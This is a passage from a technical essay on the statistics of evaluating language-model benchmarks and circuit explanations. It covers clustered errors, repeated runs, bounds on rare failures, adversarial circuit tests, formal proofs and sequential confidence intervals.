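With ten versions of each problem, MGSM's design effect implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28. The two reading benchmarks have very different ratios, so a researcher can't guess the correction from the type of task.

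Generating many questions from the same rule can make a ranking of models look more certain than it is. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions from each of 118 rules. A paired test of the top two models on 5,180 individual questions gave a t-statistic of 1.43 and a p-value of 0.15. Treating each of 116 rules as one observation lowered the t-statistic to 0.66 and raised the p-value to 0.51.

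The paper estimates an effective sample size of about 130 from a $\rho$ of about 0.9, which seems too pessimistic. Accuracy varied between rules with a standard deviation of 0.22, which suggests a $\rho$ nearer 0.25 and an effective sample size above 400. The rule-level test doesn't depend on this estimate.

The clustered formula assumes no correlation between clusters, but prompts from different templates can share other content. If the same names appear in all eight templates and the explanation mishandles one name, its failures also cluster by name, which clustering by template alone does not account for.

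### When there are only a few templates

With eight templates, the clustered formula estimates the variation between templates from eight totals, however many prompts each template has. The estimate is noisy and tends to be too low. The next table gives the true coverage of a 95% interval that uses Miller's formula and the usual multiplier of 1.96. The calculation assumes templates of equal size whose averages follow a normal distribution.

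| Templates | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | 94% |

With $k$ templates under these ideal conditions, we can restore 95% coverage by multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}$ and replacing 1.96 with the multiplier from Student's t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. That multiplier is 2.36 for eight templates and 3.18 for four.

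Real template averages are often far from normal, especially when flips are rare. In the running example, the 24 flips might fall on six of the eight templates, with two flips in each direction on each. All eight template totals would then be zero, so the clustered standard error would also be zero, and it would stay zero whatever multiplier was applied.

MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests based on clustered errors can find differences far more often than they should. They recommend also using a *wild cluster bootstrap* in most cases, which repeatedly reverses the signs of all the deviations in randomly chosen clusters. But four templates allow only 16 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125. In a later talk, *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, MacKinnon (2025) said that researchers cannot know when they have enough clusters, because other features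 of the data matter too. With eight templates, listing all eight results is probably more informative than any single error bar.

### Differences between items and between repeated answers

Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The variance of a score then has two parts. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between items in their true success rates, and let $\mu_w$ be the average variance between repeated answers to one item. For $n$ independent items answered $R$ times each,

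$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

Repeated answers reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\sigma_b^2$ is 1/12 and $\mu_w$ is 1/6. Two answers per item reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

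When the answer is a single token, as in the Mary and John task, a researcher can eliminate $\mu_w$ by using the probability of the right token as the score. Miller advises against eliminating it by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token. In a two-choice version of the example, this turns every success rate into 0 or 1 and triples $\sigma_b^2$ to 1/4. Scoring an item as correct when the model ranks Mary above John has the same effect. Answers then have no random variation, so rerunning a prompt only checks for rounding noise.

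If a new item costs no more than another run, a new item is always the better purchase. Repeats can be worthwhile when items are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write $c_p$ for the cost of a new problem and $c_g$ for the cost of one run. The number of runs per problem that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

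They measured both variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs of each problem under each of two prompts. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so averaging over repeated runs could remove little variance. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. Repeating a run became worthwhile when adding a new problem took more resources than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem were the best choice when it took as much as about 88 runs.

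The same formula gives the number of prompts to generate from each template, with templates replacing problems and prompts replacing runs. The ratio of variances becomes $(1-\rho)/\rho$, which is 9 when $\rho = 0.1$. If writing a template costs as much as running 100 prompts, the best number of prompts per template is $\sqrt{9 \times 100} = 30$.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the variation between repeated answers was usually larger than the variation between questions, so averaging several answers per question could greatly improve a comparison. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must be about 8 points to be significant in a paired comparison with one answer per problem. Averaging many answers per problem reduces this to between 2 and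 4 points.

The two results mostly concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues' limits apply to one model's score, which varies mostly because some problems are harder than others. Wang studied differences between pairs of models with similar accuracy. Such models tend to do badly on the same questions, so taking the difference removes most of the variation due to difficulty and leaves the random variation between answers to the same question. Temperature also matters. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3, and Wang found on one benchmark that variation between questions dominated at 0.2 and variation between answers dominated at 0.8.

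Comparing an explanation with its original model is a paired comparison, so Wang's result is more relevant if both models write sampled text. In that case, a researcher who wants to measure item-by-item agreement should compare the two models' success rates on each item, because two identical models that each succeed half the time on an item will disagree on about half of their paired runs.

### What repeated and reworded prompts reveal

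Treating repeated runs of a problem as separate items gives badly wrong error bars. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the median $\rho$ between runs of the same problem was 0.74. Intervals that treated all 495 runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about the same 99 problems, they were about twice as wide as necessary because they included differences in difficulty between problems as random noise.

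Repeated ratings can add even less when a language model grades the answers. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The maximum is $1/\rho$, and $\rho$ was at least 0.50 in every case, so even unlimited ratings would be worth no more than two independent ones.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, where differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first adding questions and then adding new wordings of the prompt. Repeats probably matter more for open-ended tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026),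 models were asked for uses for plastic bottles, and differences between repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the variance.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on repeated and reworded versions of questions that people find easy. It used 136 families of four prompts that differed in details such as names, clause order or image layout, and ran each prompt six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. A stricter score is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four prompts four times. The five models averaged 86% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

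If all 16 answers were independent, single-try accuracy of about 97% would give a strict score of only about 60%. If all 16 always succeeded or failed together, the strict score would also be about 97%. The actual strict score falls in between because answers to the same prompt are strongly correlated, but the correlation between different prompts in a family was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. In most families with any failure, the model succeeded on three of the four prompts in all six runs.

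With four prompts per family, these correlations give a design effect of 1.3 to 1.6, so the 544 prompts provide as much information as roughly 340 to 430 independent ones. The rewordings therefore added information. The same $\rho$ would reduce the effective sample size by a much larger factor in a narrow task with 125 prompts per template. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had caused at least one failure in a panel of models, so the scores and correlations may not apply to ordinary questions.

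Other kinds of rewording can have much larger effects. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested open models with one to eight billion parameters on 500 examples per benchmark in each of five prompt formats. One format put the instruction and list of labels before the text and the request for an answer after it. For five models on two short-text classification tasks, this format lowered accuracy in all ten cases, by 6 to 47 points. On two reasoning benchmarks, its effect ranged from −6 to +4 points.

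The largest drop was on news topics, where a three-billion-parameter model fell from 75% in the first format to 28% in the second. With 500 examples, the standard error for either format is only about two points. More examples in the first format would have made the 75% more precise but would not have revealed the drop. Larger models may be less sensitive to format, but many circuits and replacement models come from models of this size or smaller.

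### New prompts or new templates?

A sample of 1,000 prompts from 8 templates can be equivalent to about 75 independent items or to more than 1,000, depending on the population the claim covers. Suppose the explanation gets 90% of the prompts right and $\rho$ is 0.1. If the claim is about new prompts from the same eight templates, differences between templates add no sampling error, because the sample already includes every template. The variance is then $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/n$, and the standard error is 0.9 percentage points. If the claim is about new templates, the standard error is about 3.5 points, before any allowance for having only eight templates.

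Researchers usually claim to explain a model's behaviour on a whole task. The claim "this circuit performs indirect object identification" covers sentences that fit none of the researcher's templates, so it needs evidence from new templates. Standard errors clustered by template are appropriate for this claim, and the number of templates limits the precision of the estimate. A claim about "prompts of these eight forms" needs only new prompts, and 1,000 may be plenty. This narrower claim is legitimate if the researcher states it, but readers will often want the broader one, and circuit scores can differ considerably between templates.

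Even a clustered error is calculated as if the templates were random draws from all the templates that the claim covers. Eight templates written by one person in an afternoon will probably be similar, and no formula can measure how much they differ from those other people would write. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their programming problems, which were simply the most recent ones available. Asking several people to write templates independently, or adapting sentences from real text, would probably improve the evidence more than generating another thousand prompts.

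## How many items does it take to rule out rare failures?

An explanation can agree with the original model on 99% of prompts and still be wrong on every prompt of one kind, such as those that mention a kiss, if they make up only 1% of the total. Anyone who relies on the explanation for individual prompts needs an upper limit on how often it fails.

### The zero-failure bound

The researcher first has to define a failure, for example that the circuit and the model rank different names first. Suppose the true failure rate is at least $\epsilon$. The probability that $n$ independent items contain no failure is then at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than $\epsilon$, this probability has to be 5% or less:

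$$(1-\epsilon)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

This gives 59 items for a failure rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. When $\epsilon$ is small, the number of items is about $3/\epsilon$, because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and $\ln(1-\epsilon)$ is close to $-\epsilon$. The bound is one-sided, so it is slightly tighter than the exact interval in the earlier table. For 50 agreements out of 50, the lower limit on the agreement rate is 94.2% instead of 92.9%.

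If one failure turns up, the probability of seeing at most one has to be 5% or less:

$$(1-\epsilon)^n + n\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

| Failures in the sample | Items to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

A single failure raises the number of items required by nearly 60%. A researcher who tests 299 items and sees one failure can claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6%. Testing another 174 items and using the second row would not justify the 1% claim, because an explanation that fails on exactly 1% of prompts would have two chances to pass and would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

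Requiring no failures also rejects many good explanations. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes a 299-item test only 22% of the time, so a larger test that allows some failures is fairer. A test with about 1,940 items and up to 12 allowed failures has roughly an 80% chance of showing that this explanation's failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 0.8%, showing the same thing takes about 14,000 items.

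In general, the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, prove this for claims that some small set of attention heads carries the answer on more than a stated share of prompts. They also found that researchers who simply compare the observed rate with the threshold would accept claims that are false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. This happens partly because the researcher tries many sets of heads on the same prompts and needs only one to exceed the threshold.

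If an explanation might fail on whole templates, showing that it works on 95% of them takes 59 templates, not 59 prompts.

### Bounding a high percentile

Some failures are a matter of degree. A circuit might rank the right name first but give it far less probability than the model does. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measure the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on each input, then calculate an upper bound on a high percentile of those divergences.

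Let $x_q$ be the true percentile, so that a share $q$ of the population's divergences lie below it. Sort $n$ sampled divergences from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil (q+a)n \rceil$, where $a$ is a small allowance for sampling error. Call this value $\hat x_q$. The proposition gives the probability that it is a valid upper bound:

$$\Pr(\hat x_q \ge x_q) = F_{\text{Binom}}\bigl(\lceil (q+a)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, q\bigr)$$

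Here $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. The chosen value is at least $x_q$ exactly when fewer than $\lceil (q+a)n \rceil$ of the sampled values lie below $x_q$. Each sampled value lies below $x_q$ with probability $q$, so the number of values below $x_q$ follows a binomial distribution. This proof doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution of divergences, which is useful because nobody knows how heavy its tail is.

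| Percentile | Confidence | Allowance $a$ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 4 points | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 1 point | 1,282 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.5 points | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.5 points | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.05 points | 31,236 |

The row with 59 samples is the zero-failure bound in another form. It uses the last position, so the largest of 59 divergences is an upper bound for the 95th percentile, just as the largest of 299 is for the 99th. But the largest value in a sample can be far above the percentile it bounds. With 1,049 samples, the upper bound for the 99th percentile is the sixth-largest value, which is usually much closer. By the same calculation, 1,049 items are needed to show a failure rate below 1% after five failures.

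The exact formula is worth using because it requires 1,049 samples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, a standard shortcut for this kind of problem, would require 59,915.

### Why a million pairs are not a million samples

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran each circuit on task prompts with resample ablation, which gives the ablated components the values they had on a second, corrupted prompt. For each task in the main experiment, they drew 1,000 task prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran all one million pairs.

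Each task prompt appears in 1,000 of those pairs. Suppose a circuit fails on one task prompt in a thousand, whatever the corrupted prompt is. A sample of 1,000 task prompts has a $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, chance of including none of those prompts, in which case none of the one million pairs shows a failure. Someone who treated the pairs as independent would then conclude that failures are rarer than three in a million, when the true rate is one in a thousand.

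The paper therefore counts the pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which it describes as an underestimate. The count would be exact if the divergence depended only on the task prompt. With 1,000 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound for the true 99th percentile with 93.4% confidence. The paper also lists the 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles of the pairs, but 1,000 samples are too few to bound those, because even the largest of 1,000 independent values has only a 63% chance of exceeding the true 99.9th percentile.

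The lists of worst cases show the dependence. Of the ten worst pairs for the Mary and John task (indirect object identification), four share the same task prompt, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, and five share the same corrupted prompt.

### Three circuits on their worst inputs

The paper tested the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in the language model GPT-2 small, and a docstring circuit in a four-layer attention-only model. The docstring task is to name the next parameter, given a Python function's definition and a partial description of its parameters. The next table gives the KL divergences. In the random-pairs columns, any corrupted prompt could accompany any task prompt. The matched-pairs columns come from a second experiment, with a million pairs per task, in which the two prompts shared most of their details, as they had in the data used to find the circuits.

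| Circuit | Random pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Matched pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model put all its probability on one name, the circuit would give that name 55% at a divergence of 0.59 and 0.6% at a divergence of 5.15.

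Random pairing is a harsh test, but the published explanation justifies it. According to that explanation, the indirect-object circuit doesn't use the place or the object, so changing them outside the circuit should not matter, yet it evidently does. In eight of the ten worst cases, the circuit's top prediction for the next word was "them". This is a natural ending for the corrupted prompts, in which a third person gives something to two others, so the ablated components were passing on information from the wrong prompt.

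Matched pairs are closer to what the discoverers claimed, and the averages are far better, but the tail is still long. The worst indirect-object case is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst cases listed, the model predicts the recipient's name, while the circuit confidently predicts the giver's.

Three of the dataset's eight objects are romantic (a ring, a kiss and a necklace), and they account for eight of the ten worst matched cases. Grouping all the random pairs by object confirmed that kisses and necklaces do especially badly in the highest percentiles. The paper's hypothesis is that components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when romantic items appear. That can't be the whole explanation, because every non-romantic case on both lists of ten involves a basketball.

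The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst random pairs, its first choice was always the same as the model's. Divergence was high in those pairs because they combine a late year such as 1694, after which few two-digit endings are valid, with a corrupted prompt whose year ends in 01, after which almost all are. With matched pairs the divergence never exceeded 0.60, but the number of failures still depends on how a failure is defined. In six of the ten worst matched cases, the prompt described a war, treaty or similar event that began in 1520, and the model's first choice was 30 while the circuit's was 21. Both answers are correct, so right-or-wrong scoring would count no failures and a test of identical outputs would count six.

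This circuit nevertheless failed Shi and colleagues' equivalence test, but a small shortfall on nearly every input is enough to fail that test.

### Later circuits and the model's own mistakes

Circuits found with better methods can still fail to reproduce most of a model's rare errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 indirect-object prompts from 15 families of templates. GPT-2 small got 884 of them wrong. The researchers then measured how often the original hand-built circuit and three circuits found by automated methods gave the same answer as the model. Under mean ablation, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

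For the hand-built circuit, these figures give an overall agreement of about 98.8%. Roughly 60% of the disagreements come from the 0.9% of prompts that the model gets wrong. A typical test would not reveal this, because a random sample of 200 prompts contains fewer than two model errors on average and has a 17% chance of containing none. Collecting 59 errors by random sampling takes about 6,700 prompts.

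Finding the errors takes little compute, however, because it requires running only the original model. Zhang and colleagues tested the circuits on all 884 errors and 10,000 of the other prompts.

Circuits may agree with the model less often on its errors because those errors are close calls, which any small disturbance could flip. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. On some multiple-choice science questions, the gap disappeared. For one circuit in an eight-billion-parameter model, agreement on correct answers was 80.0% overall but 46.7% on the close calls, below its 54.9% on errors. On the indirect-object task, the gap persisted for every circuit. On the docstring task, one automated circuit matched a larger share of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

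Adding 63 components to the hand-built circuit, each an attention head at a particular position, let it reproduce many more of the model's errors. On 26,000 fresh prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions of the same structure reached at most 41% agreement on errors.

The extended circuit also provides some evidence that the object matters. It reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack", the extended circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of those 137 prompts. They did not establish which property of the object causes the errors.

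No sample from the usual templates can reveal failures on other kinds of sentence. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the same hand-built circuit on 200 prompts from each of several variants. On the standard prompts, the circuit's preference for the right name was 0.895 times as strong as the model's. On the DoubleIO variant, it was 1.285 times as strong, because the variant weakened the model's preference much more than the circuit's.

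### Where random sampling runs out

Because the zero-failure bound needs about $3/\epsilon$ items, showing that failures are rarer than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 items, and showing that they are rarer than one in a billion takes about three billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when an event's probability is far below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ almost always contains no examples of it. The sample then can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ as too small to estimate by plain sampling.

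A narrow task sometimes has a population small enough to test completely. The Mary and John template described earlier generates 3.96 million prompts. Finding no failures in a sample of 299 is still consistent with 39,600 failures among them, and a sample of 2,995 with 3,960. Running a small model and its circuit on all 3.96 million would eliminate sampling error for that template and one fixed way of ablating.

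### Searching for failures

When the population is too large for that, a researcher can search for failures instead of relying on a random sample to contain them. They can use an optimiser, as Bushnaq and colleagues did in their test of removed pieces, or inspect the worst cases from a large sample.

A search can refute the claim that an explanation never fails, but it doesn't estimate how often failures occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how an optimiser can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence for the explanation, and how weak depends on how good the search is. Researchers can recover the frequency of failures only if they know how much more likely the search was to pick each prompt than ordinary use would be,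 and weight the results accordingly.

A search is most useful for suggesting groups to test separately. After noticing the kisses and necklaces, a researcher could draw fresh prompts for each of the eight objects. If she tested 99 prompts per object, 792 in total, and found no failures, she could claim with 95% confidence that all eight failure rates are below 5%. A claim about only one object would need 59 prompts, but making eight claims gives her eight chances to be wrong, so each object needs more.

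### Proofs built from an explanation

A proof can cover every input without running the model on each one. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible sequences, so the researchers could also compute the models' true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

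Their explanation is that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The proofs use this explanation to varying degrees:

| Proof | Average accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) |
| Use all of the explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) |

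The proof in the middle row uses the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that combine them. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The proof in the last row needs even fewer cases because it treats parts of the model separately. For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes the worst possible value. Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation*.

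Under pessimal ablation, the guarantee depends on the quality of the explanation, because a vague or wrong explanation leaves more to worst-case assumptions, which weaken the guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models that the explanation described more faithfully. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can assess an explanation of this kind however a researcher found it. But the theorem is about the model's accuracy and does not directly bound how often the explanation and the model disagree.

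The guarantees are also loose. The middle proof only shows that the error rate is at most 4.7%, while the true rate is 0.08%. A random sample of 63 sequences with no errors would give the same limit with 95% confidence, and these models would pass that test about 95% of the time. The proof gives certainty rather than 95% confidence, which matters most if someone might choose inputs to trigger errors.

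Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models is small errors that the explanation doesn't account for. In practice these errors largely cancel, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up. When the researchers approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

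Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a property closer to faithfulness. They stack a circuit and its original model into one network with a shared input, then use a program called a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. The guarantee covers every input within a small distance of chosen images. A second version fixes the images and covers every value the ablated components could have for inputs in such a region.

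They tested image classifiers commonly used to benchmark verifiers. For comparison, they found circuits the usual way, by checking agreement on sampled inputs, then checked whether those circuits stayed within tolerance throughout the region.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Time per sampled circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
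| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held throughout, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. So agreement on sampled images was poor evidence of agreement on nearly identical ones. The proofs don't settle the sampling question, because they cover the neighbourhoods of particular images and not the population of images. It is also less clear what a small continuous change to a text prompt would be, since replacing one name with another is a discrete change. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset.

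If a proof is too demanding, a researcher can try to estimate the failure rate from the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies this approach, and its *AlgZoo* includes a trained model with ten parameters that picks out the smaller of two numbers. The model's answer depends on which side of a line the pair of numbers falls. In two of the six regions that make up the model's behaviour, the weights tilt this line away from the correct one by about one part in 2,048. The model is wrong when the pair falls between the two lines, which gives an error rate of about one in 13,000. Showing by random sampling that the rate is no higher than that would take about 39,000 items, even if none of them failed.

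In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a similar approach sometimes estimated probabilities with an error below 30% even when they were 100 times too small to estimate by sampling with the same amount of computation. But those networks had random weights, and the method does not yet work on trained ones. For a trained model with 432 parameters, ARC has not found an estimate from the weights that is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

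## Can an evaluator stop early or hunt for failures without spoiling the result?

The sample sizes so far assume that a researcher fixes the number of items in advance, draws them at random and looks at the results once. Few people do this when every item requires a full run of a replacement model. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models that read images understand price charts, notes that evaluators routinely stop early because of budget limits, withdrawn models or interim results. Stopping for reasons unrelated to the results does no harm, but stopping because they look good, or steering the sample towards suspected failures, distorts the result unless the analysis allows for it.

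### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

Suppose a researcher calculates a 95% interval after every 50 items and stops as soon as it favours her explanation. Each extra check raises the chance that she will stop on a result that is favourable only by luck. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the standard figures for how often repeated tests at the 5% level find a difference between two equally good treatments as the data accumulate.

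| Looks | Chance of at least one false difference | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |

With unlimited looks, a false difference is certain to appear eventually. These figures count errors in both directions, so a researcher who stops only for a favourable result makes roughly half as many. With ten looks, that error rate is still about 10%, compared with 2.5% for a single look.

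The textbook formulas are least reliable at the earliest checks. TOST passes at any margin when no answers have flipped, so a researcher who ran it after every item could declare equivalence after the first one.

If the evaluator knows how many times she will look, she can use the stricter levels in the last column. With five looks, her interval must be about 23% wider than for a single look. Pocock applies this method to a lymphoma trial in which tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. The p-value at the fifth and last analysis was about 0.04, which would be significant in a single test but is above the 0.0158 threshold for five looks. Pocock calls the result "interesting but inconclusive".

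Dividing 5% by the number of looks also works, but it is usually too strict because each look reuses the data from earlier looks, so their errors tend to coincide (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017, *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*). For ten looks, division gives a level of 0.5% per look, about half of what Pocock's calculation allows.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

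A *confidence sequence* removes the need to plan the looks. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, one after each item, that all contain the true value $\theta$ at once with a stated probability:

$$\Pr(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1-\delta$$

An ordinary 95% interval limits the chance of error to 5% only if the sample size is chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence at $\delta = 0.05$, the researcher can check the interval after every item and stop for any reason, and the interval she stops with still has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that such an interval can be less than twice as wide as an ordinary one. Matching the ordinary interval's width could therefore take up to four times as many items.

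A simple way to build such a sequence starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, it gives an interval of $\pm\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ around the average, whatever the variance of the scores. To cover every look, one can give look $n$ its own error probability, $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many looks. The construction is easy to check, but it is wasteful in the way Wetterslev and colleagues describe, because it treats errors at different looks as if they never coincided.

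### Betting against a value

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get much narrower sequences by imagining a gambler. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that $m$ is wrong. Let $B_t$ be the score on item $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $\lambda_t$ be the stake, which the gambler sets before seeing that score. The capital after $n$ items is

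$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,(B_t-m)\bigr)$$

A positive stake wins when the score is above $m$ and loses when it is below. If $m$ is the average, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at 1, whatever the betting strategy. By Ville's inequality (1939), the capital then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would have an expected capital above 1. The confidence sequence consists of all values of $m$ against which the capital has not yet reached $1/\delta$, which is 20 for 95% confidence. The capital is an e-value, like those that Koobs and Koning use to choose margins after seeing the data.

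A researcher can use any rule for the stakes that looks only at past scores. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses one that starts at zero, raises the stake after wins and caps it at 0.5. Suppose the explanation agrees with the original model on every item, so that every score is 1, and the researcher wants to rule out an agreement rate of 0.90. Each agreement multiplies the capital by $1 + 0.1\lambda_t$:

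| Item | Stake | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.022 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.066 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.119 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.175 |
| 63 | 0.50 | 19.9 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 20.9 |

From item 4 onwards the capital grows by 5% per item, and it passes 20 at item 64. Lower agreement rates have already been ruled out by then, because each agreement adds more to the capital from betting against them.

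A disagreement at item 30 would cut the capital by 45%. The rule would then bet on further disagreements for the next eight items before returning to bets on agreement, and the capital would not reach 20 until item 93.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee applies these sequences to explanations of neural networks. The method requires the researcher to write the claim as an average over two declared distributions:

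$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

$X$ is an input from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from the distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. When the explanation is a simplified model, $Y$ can be 1 if the simplified model gives the same output as the original under matching interventions and 0 otherwise. $\theta$ is then the simplified model's faithfulness. The researcher runs interventions one at a time, updates the confidence sequence after each one, and stops once its lower end rises above the threshold.

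The first experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98% accuracy. Asiaee simplified its 512-unit second hidden layer in several ways. Each trial randomly selected some of the remaining units, each with probability $p$, and set them to the values they had on a second image. This was done in both the simplified and original networks, and the trial scored 1 if the two networks then predicted the same digit. The table shows three simplifications that kept 256 units. Merging uses linear maps to estimate the effect of the missing units from those that remain.

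| Simplification | Faithfulness at $p=0.5$ | Faithfulness at $p=0.1$ | Samples to show 0.90 at $p=0.1$, betting | Same, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the units that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merge units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
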